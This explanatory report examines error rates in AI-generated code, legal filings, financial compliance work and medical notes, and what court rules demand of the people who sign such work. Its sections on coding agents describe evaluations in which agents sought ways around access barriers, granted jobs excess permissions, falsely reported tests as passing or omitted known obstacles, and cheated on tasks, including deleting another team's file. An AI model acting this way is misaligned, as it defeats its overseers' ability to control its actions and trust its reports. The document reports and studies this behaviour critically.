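Hillah and colleagues cite two security studies from the early years of coding assistants. An audit of GitHub Copilot found exploitable weaknesses in about 40% of the programs it wrote for security-sensitive scenarios. In an experiment with 47 people, those who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, but believed it was more secure. The 40% figure is too old to indicate how often current agents write insecure code. The finding about misplaced confidence may be less dated because it concerns people, although developers have had several years to learn caution.

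More recently, OpenAI used its own employees' coding tasks to simulate how new models would behave at work, then examined each model's reasoning for misconduct. Across 50,319 matched tasks, GPT-6 Sol received a low-severity flag on 14.8%, down from 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest falls were in ignored instructions, concealed uncertainty and deception. More serious flags were rare, with 42 for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

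The flags describe how the agent behaved, so a flag on one task in seven does not mean that one program in seven was defective. An agent can ignore an instruction and still produce code that works, and it can misread a retention rule in good faith and receive no flag. The figures do suggest that developers can't assume an agent followed every instruction.

GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, sometimes gave automated jobs broader permissions than they needed. If the bank's deletion program ran with full administrator rights, it could pass every test of whether it deletes the right records and still break the common security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

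An agent can also break a rule while it works without leaving any trace in the finished code. In another of OpenAI's tests, models met a barrier partway through an office task, such as a message denying them access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the controls that would probably stop many such attempts in a real product. But if an agent reads customer files that its user had no right to open, the bank may have to report a breach, even if the resulting code is good.

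### False reports of success

When an agent finishes, it normally writes a short report of what it did. The model generates this report too, so it can be false even if the code is fine. An agent might write that all 48 tests pass when three failed or when it never ran them. This confident error about its own work is particularly damaging because the reader uses the report to decide how much else to check. If the bank files the report as its record of testing, that record is also false.

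OpenAI tests models on coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, including false claims to have completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. In a simpler test, the model gets a question that calls for a search while the search tool is broken, and the test checks whether the answer mentions the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

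OpenAI reports these large improvements only as ratios. A fourfold fall could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%, and the officer would treat a model's reports very differently in the two cases. The tests also left out the standard instructions that OpenAI's products use to discourage such claims, so even the underlying rates would not apply to normal use.

The trend has since partly reversed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test named "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, states that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent that couldn't connect to the bank's archive might test its deletion program on ten made-up accounts and report that the tests passed. Every statement in that report would be true, but the officer would still come away with a false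 belief, which she could not correct by checking the statements one by one.

### Cheating on the task

False reports are different from reward hacking, though people often confuse the two. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking, or cheating, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An agent that deletes a failing test and then accurately reports that all remaining tests pass has cheated without making a false report. An agent can also make a false report without cheating, for example if it does its best on the task but says the tests passed when it never ran them.

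Cheating is hard to measure because, as Efroni points out, both human inspectors and AI judges can miss it. Efroni's solution is to plant loopholes in the tasks and automatically detect when an agent uses them.

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

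The table gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated. The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
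| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios are Gray Swan's own, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat at a bank. The differences between models are large enough to matter when a firm chooses one. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table, but it is also one of the two models that became more likely to omit obstacles from their reports. A firm that picks a model for its low cheating rate therefore still has to check the model's reports on its work.

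### Whether compilers and tests make code the easiest case

Many programmers would object that code is a poor example of the checking problem, because a compiler or test suite can examine a program in seconds, at almost no cost, after every change. Legal memos have nothing comparable. An agent can also run the tests itself and fix what fails before anyone sees the code.

The objection is largely right for errors that stop the program. It also holds for errors like the missing leap day, if somebody wrote a test for them. Automatic checks also work well for many coding standards. MISRA C, a standard for car software, forbids functions that call themselves, and an analysis program can flag most of these functions.

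A lower error rate for generated code may save the developer a lot of time but save the compliance officer none. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a year. Sixty are calls to invented functions that stop the program, 30 are errors that tests could catch, and 10 break a requirement that no test covers. If the compiler and trial runs expose all 60 and the tests catch 80% of the 30, then 16 errors are left, and only someone who knows the requirement can find ten of them. If a better model then stops inventing functions, the total falls from 100 errors to 40, but the same 16 remain. The numbers are made up, but the pattern holds for any similar mix.

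Tests are also weaker evidence when the agent is working to pass them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated afterward.

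A rate of one third is far above Gray Swan's figures for the best models, probably in part because Vaid's instructions made passing the tests the only standard. A developer who tells an agent to "make the tests pass" sets nearly the same standard. Passing the tests is stronger evidence that the code is correct if the agent could neither see nor change them.

The objection is strongest when somebody turns the legal requirement itself into a test. An officer who has read the retention rule could ask for a test that closes an account, moves the clock forward six years and checks that the records are still there. The program that keeps records for only five years would fail. She reads the rule once, and the test then checks every later version of the program without more work from her, whereas someone has to read each new memo. Formal verification, which a later section covers, goes further by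 proving that a program meets a written specification, though the specification can contain the same misreading of the rule.

Testing works for a requirement that can be stated as a number or a clear condition, if someone other than the agent writes the test. It works less well for a duty to take "appropriate" security measures, because the officer has to judge what is appropriate before anyone can test for it. Even a good test can go out of date. If the law changes the retention period from seven years to eight and nobody updates the test, the program will keep passing while it deletes records a year too soon.

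## How often legal, financial and medical output is wrong

Researchers can't check a legal brief or a doctor's note by compiling it, as they can with code, so they usually have to look up each citation or read each source to measure how often such documents are wrong. Companies have often replaced the models by the time the results appear, so most of the available figures describe models that are at least about a year old.

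### Court documents drafted by ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues, who sorted the errors in real court filings into five types, also measured how often ChatGPT makes up cases. They took filings in which AI had invented citations and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them. They then gave every prompt to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each model had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which people without a lawyer are likely to use.

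The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the name and the volume and page number belonged to different cases. "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" failed, for example, because the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

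The eight models together wrote 736 documents, so a typical document had about 11 citations. The last column below shows how many documents with that many citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation if the errors were independent.

| Model | Hallucinated citations | Documents with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 53% |

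The rise after 2024 is too large to be due to chance, and its cause is unclear. Newer models citing more obscure cases can't fully explain it, because GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate even though it cited more obscure cases than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o models fell as low as 105.

Obscure cases take longer to check. A lawyer knows what *Miranda v. Arizona* decided and can spot a misuse at once, but she will probably have to find and read a case that few courts have cited. Newer models also put more citations in each document. If a model halves its error rate and doubles its citations, the document contains as many false citations as before, and the compliance officer has twice as many citations to look up. Liu's group adds that cheaper drafting will probably lead people to file more documents.

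All of these rates leave out real cases cited for the wrong point, so the 6.57% is a minimum. If GPT-5.1 had cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule about defamation pleadings, which the opinion doesn't address, the citation would have counted as correct. Finding such errors would have meant reading thousands of opinions and comparing each with the sentence that relied on it.

### Mistakes in briefs written by people

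A model's error rate means little without the error rate of the people it would replace. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of lawyers' errors by accident while building a test for citation checkers, which a later section covers. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them, assuming that the originals had no errors. But some of the passages that a GPT-5 checker flagged contained mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves.

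The researchers found 17 clear errors. Seven were misspelled case names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The others were five misquotations, three wrong volume numbers and two wrong page references. One brief quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when the court had written "so abstract and sweeping".

The excerpts contain about 4,200 citations, so the 17 mistakes come to about 0.4%. None was an invented case. Only the three wrong volume numbers would clearly have counted as hallucinations in the ChatGPT experiment. Even counting four citations that the researchers could not resolve, the human rate by that definition is below 0.2%, and GPT-5.1's was more than thirty times as high.

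The human figure is also a minimum, since the researchers examined only what the checker flagged. Appellate briefs are among the most careful documents that lawyers produce, so the average human filing is probably worse. The check also did not measure how often lawyers misdescribe real cases, which they do, sometimes deliberately. Fabrication did happen before language models, however. A federal court in Puerto Rico discussed a made-up citation in 2009.

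The argument that people make mistakes too is therefore a weak defence of the ChatGPT models when they invent cases. It may well be a good defence when they misdescribe real ones, but nobody has measured how often people do this.

### Research tools sold to lawyers

Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products, unlike the free version of ChatGPT. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the published version of their study for hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. These are percentages of answers, and they count answers that cited real sources that didn't support the text, so they can't be compared directly with the 6.57% of citations that GPT-5.1 made up.

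The test dates from 2024 and is now mainly useful as a starting point. HalluHard's later rate of about a third on legal questions with search doesn't rule out improvement since then, because HalluHard scored single claims, used a different judge and tested general models instead of legal products.

Invented references seem to be disappearing. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over time. The study found that the newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist. Almost half of the known weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

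That last trend could matter if the officer asks which rule lets the bank delete records after five years, when the rule requires keeping them for seven. A model inclined to agree with her might name the real rule but give the period as five years.

### Filings that courts have caught

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712. Eleven months later, by 23 November 2026, it had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

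However, the quarterly figures have been falling. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools. Lawyers are not using AI less. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

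The counts for recent quarters will probably rise, because some cases enter the database late. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so more than 200 of the older cases must have been added after that. The fourth quarter was also less than eight weeks old, and at the same pace it would end at about 200 cases, which would still be a steep fall.

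Liu and colleagues reported that filings with fabricated citations were increasing year over year. This is compatible with the quarterly decline, since 2026 already has more cases than all earlier years combined.

Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right about invented cases in court, but his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't support a general error rate. It includes a filing only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Invented cases are the easiest errors for an opponent to expose, while misdescribed cases are harder to notice, and no opponent reads the memos in a bank's files.

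Hicks points out that most of the people in the database represented themselves. The officer is better trained than they are and has access to better sources, so the count is weak evidence of how often someone like her would be misled by false output.

### Reasons for closing a money-laundering alert

Banks run software that flags unusual transactions. An analyst then has to decide whether to dismiss each alert, keep watching the customer or escalate the case to an investigator, and write down why. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested whether language models could make and explain these decisions. Their main dataset had 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million synthetic transactions, modelled on confidential data from a real bank.

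The study compared three systems. The simplest was a model that received only the alert and the related transactions. The second also received numbered evidence, such as policy extracts and customer details, and had to cite it by number. The third also tested the model's reasons by removing an item of evidence the model had identified as important, or changing a key fact, and running the model again to see whether the decision and the explanation changed accordingly.

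| Result | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to evidence that exists | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose facts appear in the cited evidence | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rate of wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that were escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

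"Invented policy" means that the model relied on a policy that is not in the collection. The model might write in its explanation that the bank's policy exempts restaurants from review for cash deposits below a certain amount. An analyst who accepts this will close the alert, and the file will look sound until an examiner asks to see the policy. Even the best system, at 2%, would give a busy team such claims fairly often.

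The tests also showed that some stated reasons had no bearing on the decision. When Torres and colleagues removed an item that the model had cited, the model alone adjusted properly only 39% of the time. Retrieval raised this to 57% and the full system to 76%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the full system's citation was real but apparently did not affect the decision.

The researchers compared the language models with simple fixed rules, which are closer to what many banks already use, but did not measure human analysts on the same alerts. The rules caught slightly more of the suspicious alerts than the best language model system, 78% against 75%, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. Investigators would have faced four to five false alarms for every real case, compared with about one for the model. A bank could reasonably prefer the model for sorting alerts and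 still distrust the reasons it writes.

These numbers probably overstate how accurate the output is. The data is synthetic, and the researchers wrote the policy collection themselves. The automatic check for support looks for the right names and figures in the cited evidence, so it can pass a sentence that draws the wrong conclusion from them. The paper also doesn't name the models, so it is hard to judge how a current one would do.

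### Questions about EU financial rules

Banks can ask the European Banking Authority or the European Securities and Markets Authority how to read an EU rule, and both publish their answers. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,138 of these questions and gave them to two open 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.3 and Apertus. The models received the background to each question and the name of the law, but not its text. Three other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the official ones.

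Both models scored between 4.1 and 4.6 for staying coherently on topic, but only between 1.9 and 2.4 for accuracy. The low accuracy is no guide to what the officer would get from a current product, because neither model is close to today's best and a bank would normally supply the text of the law. But the gap between the scores is a rare measurement of confident error in a regulatory setting. It supports the argument's second premise, since an answer's clarity was almost no guide to whether it was right.

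The researchers then trained a much smaller model in several ways to see whether they could improve its citations. They scored these with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines two shares: how many of the cited provisions appear in the official answer, and how many of the official answer's provisions the model cited. If the official answer cites two articles and the model cites five, including one of the two, the shares are 0.2 and 0.5, and

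$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 + 0.5} \approx 0.29.$$

One version of the small model learned by imitating good answers. It cited about five provisions per answer, while versions trained by other methods cited fewer than two. The AI judges rewarded this, raising its score for citation quality by 0.42 points and preferring its answers to the untrained model's on 68% of questions. But its F1 fell from 0.245 to 0.181.

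Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that the judges took a large number of citations as proof of good grounding, and that most of the extra citations were unsupported. F1 is a little harsh here, because a provision can be relevant even if the regulator didn't mention it. Still, two of the judges barely agreed about citation quality, although all three agreed fairly well about accuracy. A firm that chooses a compliance tool based on AI-scored tests could end up with the one that pads its answers with citations.

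### Spotting market manipulation

Stock exchanges and brokers have to watch for traders who manipulate prices, for example by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can trade. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on this task in *ReguSim*. Each model saw a marked trading record with up to four neighbouring records on either side, and decided whether the marked one belonged to a manipulation pattern. The 900 marked records covered five patterns, and half of the records were manipulative.

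| Detector | Manipulative records caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Fable | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 60% | 71% |
| Fixed rules | 72% | 80% | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 90% | 89% |

(F1 here is an average over 45 groups of records, so it doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

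The best language models only matched a set of fixed rules. Logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method, beat all of them using the same visible records. It had an advantage because it was trained on 900 labelled examples, while the language models were given none. But a bank with past cases on file could train such a classifier too, so the comparison is fair for a bank choosing between the two methods.

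Claude Fable's figures imply that it flagged about a quarter of the innocent records. Manipulation is rare in real markets, so a smaller share of its flags would be right there. If one record in a hundred were manipulative, only about 3% of its flags would be right.

In an easier version of the test, the models had also relied on account names that hinted at each trader's role, a clue they would not normally have. Replacing these with neutral names lowered the models' F1 scores by 8 to 18 points, even though the trades were unchanged. A good score on a vendor's demonstration data could also depend on such clues.

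Luo and colleagues also had models place trades themselves, in a simulation whose software blocked any order that broke the rules. In one run, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, stated a rule correctly and then placed an order that broke it. The model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band" within which trading was allowed. It then ordered the sale of 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with all regulatory constraints.

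Among the newer models, the software rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Astra's rate was lowest partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions, and each of those counted as a rejection rate of zero. Excluding sessions without orders, the rates would be roughly 15% for Astra and 13% for Claude Fable. A compliance officer comparing tools would need to know how often each one placed no orders.

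In a final experiment, models reviewed 128 orders that broke the simulation's rules or limits. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw only the order, the rules and the state of the account. When it could also read the trader's written justification, it approved 19. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced this to 2. The justification had no clear effect on the other models, so the problem may be specific to Claude Fable. It would still be a concern for a bank that asks AI to review AI-written reasons.

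### Clinical notes and medical guidelines

Even with search, many of the claims that models made about medical guidelines in HalluHard lacked proper support. The rates don't show how serious the errors were, because a wrong dose that could harm a patient counts the same as a correct dose attributed to the wrong page of a guideline, which is a problem for an auditor.

A tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to sign can add something nobody said, such as an examination that didn't take place, or leave something out. It works from the conversation and doesn't need to cite anything, so citation errors are rare.

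Hallucination rates do not capture omissions, because they measure only the statements a document contains. If a medical note contains 50 true statements but omits the patient's penicillin allergy, its hallucination rate is zero. A doctor who checks the note line by line will approve every line, and she will notice the omission only if she remembers the conversation or goes back to the recording. The same problem occurs outside medicine, for example when a suspicious-activity report leaves out the largest transfer.

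Medical answers also depend on a research literature that now contains invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories, including PubMed Central, which holds biomedical research. Its conservative estimate is that these papers gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Screening by journals and repositories caught only a fraction. A model with search could correctly cite one of these papers for a claim that rests on a study that doesn't exist.

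### Public bodies and consultants

Governments have strong reasons to adopt these tools. In Germany, more than a million of the roughly 5.4 million public sector employees are due to retire by 2030. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for German public administration that includes faithfulness, the degree to which a model's answer is grounded in the document it was given. Faithfulness scores across 39 models ranged from 0.20 to 0.83. Large models averaged 0.81, while small ones averaged 0.61 and varied widely.

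Legal questions were the hardest, with an average score of 0.54, compared with 0.76 on each of the other two sets. The legal documents were long, at around 5,500 words, and used precise terms that models tend to paraphrase.

A score of 0.83 doesn't mean that 17% of an answer was false, because the grader, GPT-4o Mini, matched wording very literally and took off marks for correct paraphrases. Dalerci and colleagues call the measure coarse. If a rule allows one month from notification and the model writes "a month from when you get the letter", the grader might mark it down. The deduction might be right in a legal answer, since the law can treat a letter as delivered on a day when nobody opened it. The models tested are also old now, so the benchmark is more useful for showing which kinds of document cause trouble than for predicting an error rate.

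In November 2026, the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) relayed a Guardian report that a senior Crown Prosecution Service prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. If so, a rule against drafting with chatbots would not have prevented it.

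Reported AI hallucinations are still uncommon in UK legal cases. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of suspected and confirmed examples reached 100 in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

Some of the other examples come from consultants, including Deloitte's partly refunded report for the Australian government. In June 2026, Hale reported the same kind of problem in a publication by KPMG, another of the largest accounting and consulting firms (*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, 2026). Reports like these usually pass through several people before publication, so the errors survived whatever review the firms carried out. Nobody knows how many similar reports contain errors that no outsider has looked for.

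### Real sources, wrong claims

Reference failures have fallen faster than content failures wherever researchers have measured both. In the money-laundering experiment, moving from a model alone to the full system cut the share of nonexistent citations by a factor of 19, from 38% to 2%, but cut the share of sentences unsupported by the cited evidence by a factor of only about four, from 46% to 12%. Search had a similar effect on HalluHard's research questions. Rakhmasari and colleagues cite another study in which only 39% to 77% of frontier models' cited claims were correct and retrieval did not close the gap.

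This is probably because a program can reject any answer that cites a nonexistent case or evidence number, but the available automatic judges make too many mistakes to determine whether a source supports a sentence.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit noted the same change in February 2026, observing that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder for a judge to find than invented cases, which may partly explain why the count of court cases is falling. If models now misdescribe real cases in some filings where they would once have invented them, fewer errors will reach the database even if the filings are no more accurate.

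In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, such an error survived a correction. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that the defendants accused the other side of fabricating quotations and inventing legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new brief no longer had quotation marks around the false passages, but it still described the cases inaccurately, which a search for the case names would not have revealed.

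## What the rules demand of the person who signs

The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* had to answer for the brief whichever tool had drafted it. The argument's third premise, that the rules require someone to check the output, claims more than that. A rule can make any of four demands on a compliance officer who uses a language model:

- She answers for the result, so an error in it is her error.
- She reviews it before anyone relies on it.
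- She can show afterwards that the review took place.
- She keeps certain tools out of certain tasks altogether.

If the signer's bank only held her accountable for a memo, she could read every source it cites, or read half of them and accept the risk. The premise depends on a duty to review, and in its strongest form that duty must cover every statement in every document.

### Opinion 512

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, is the main national guidance for US lawyers on generative AI. It is advisory because each state makes its own binding rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. She may check less if prior testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results" (quoted in *From Process to Evidence*).

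The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts. If she has read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries of it accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the others. She can't rely on a sample in this way for court filings. Before she submits anything to a court, she has to review the citations and the analysis and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a decision that the court must follow. Nothing in the draft shows that such a case is missing, and *From Process to Evidence* concludes that she can find it only by redoing the research.

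A commentary in the National Law Review calls the allowance for lighter checking inconsistent, because the opinion itself describes generative AI as "a rapidly moving target" and a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may be no guide to its reliability today. This is a good objection to relying on general familiarity with a tool. It is much weaker against the contract example, where the lawyer tests the tool on the kind of document she needs it for and could do so the same week. But test results still go out of date, and a model's performance can change even when its name stays the same.

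A tool's good record on one task can also be a poor guide to how it will do on a new one. *From Process to Evidence* gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool successfully to summarise short documents and now asks it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones.

The paper's main complaint is that hardly anyone has the evidence to justify lighter checking. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Existing research measures how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. A lawyer without such evidence can decline the task, do without the tool, use it only for the parts she can verify, verify everything, or verify what she can and accept the risk on the rest. The paper treats all five as permissible, though some may leave her liable. Outside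 court, then, Opinion 512 doesn't support the strongest form of the premise.

### New York's model rule

The New York State Unified Court System took a stricter line in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), which added Part 161 to the state's court rules from 1 June. Part 161's general policy is that lawyers may use AI and courts should not make them disclose it, since the same duties apply to every paper they file. But Part 161 also contains a model rule, which each court can choose whether to adopt.

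Where a court adopts this rule, anyone who prepares a paper with AI must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains nothing fabricated or fictitious. By signing, they certify both that they did the review and that the paper contains no such material. A lawyer who checked diligently but missed an invented case has therefore signed a false certificate, although the court decides whether to punish her.

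The model rule makes no allowance for prior testing. A tool with a perfect record over 10,000 citations needs the same review as a newly installed one. People who represent themselves have the same duty, though they are the least able to carry it out.

The certificate covers "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material", which mostly means reference failures and presumably includes invented quotations. If a brief cites a real case for a point the case doesn't decide, the certificate is less clearly false, and a court might have to rely on older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments. The strictest duty to check therefore applies most clearly to fabricated material, which is becoming rarer.

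Under the court system's interim AI policy for its own staff, general-purpose AI tools are not suitable "for legal writing and legal research", according to *From Process to Evidence*. A judge's clerk should therefore not research a point with a chatbot, although the lawyers in the same case are free to use one.

Some federal courts also require a written statement about the use of AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Judge Broderick in New York requires a certification when a party has used generative AI to draft a filing, but not when it used the AI for research. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of the brief. Such statements put a lawyer on record, but they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the filing. The exemption for research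 is odd, because research is one way invented cases get into briefs.

### What judges have punished

This happened on one side of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees. Both sides filed briefs citing nonexistent cases, six in all. On 8 June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock punished all four lawyers. The table is based on the *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi.

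| Lawyer | What the lawyer did | Fine | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's lead lawyer | Used an AI research tool and verified nothing, against her firm's policy | $3,500 | Removed from the case, two-year ban from the court |
| Plaintiff's lead lawyer | Used an AI drafting program and verified nothing; her firm had no policy | $2,500 | The same, plus a course on AI and legal ethics |
| Plaintiff's local lawyer | Signed without checking the citations | $1,000 | Removed from the case |
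| City's local lawyer | Let the lead lawyer sign for him without reading the briefs | $1,000 | Removed from the case |

The largest fine went to the city's lead lawyer, a partner who had ignored her firm's AI policy. The policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output independently, and Judge Aycock treated her disregard of it as a sign of bad faith. The judge also found that the lawyer knew the tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law. Even a long record of good results in Texas cases would not have justified trusting it here.

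*From Process to Evidence* uses the case to criticise such policies, because this one told lawyers to verify but did not specify how much verification the tool and task required. That seems generous to the lawyer, who had verified nothing and would have discovered the problem by looking up four case names.

She also pointed out that her legal arguments were correct even though the cases were invented. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted an earlier decision that called such a coincidence "a stroke of pure luck". She had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a lawyer to make an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before presenting a paper to the court. A lawyer who skips this inquiry breaks the rule even if her arguments turn out to be correct. Good faith isn't enough either, since judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done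 at the moment of signing.

A judge would be very unlikely to accept that a lawyer reasonably cited a case she had never opened, even though the word "reasonable" in principle leaves room for lighter checking. The two local lawyers had not used AI and did not know that their colleagues had. Judge Aycock found that they had been careless but had not acted in bad faith, and still removed them.

Restrepo and colleagues argue that spot checks are inadequate because a model can produce a long run of correct law and then start inventing it, just when the reader has come to trust the model. Their evidence is a calculation with a drastically simplified model, in which they chose the numbers representing correct law, invented law and two other kinds of content. The calculation shows how such a switch could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

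Penalties vary widely. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* five days before the *Withers* order. In a Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. Restrepo and colleagues add that a failure to verify doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, and that courts have declined to impose them where nobody established bad faith.

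An AI policy can protect the firm without protecting the person who signs. In 2025, a judge found that the law firm Butler Snow had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", but removed three of its lawyers from the case, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

The fines often do the least damage. In *Withers*, Judge Aycock cancelled the trial, referred all four lawyers for disciplinary proceedings and gave both clients 60 days to find new lawyers. A California lawyer in a Massachusetts case has to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' legal costs and can no longer represent his clients there, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. But the threat of punishment doesn't reliably make people check. Two months after apologising to Judge Aycock in person, the plaintiff's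 lead lawyer filed two more documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and accuracy apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The rules could cover a language model that the officer's bank used to assess loan applicants in Europe, but they would not normally cover her memo about a filing deadline.

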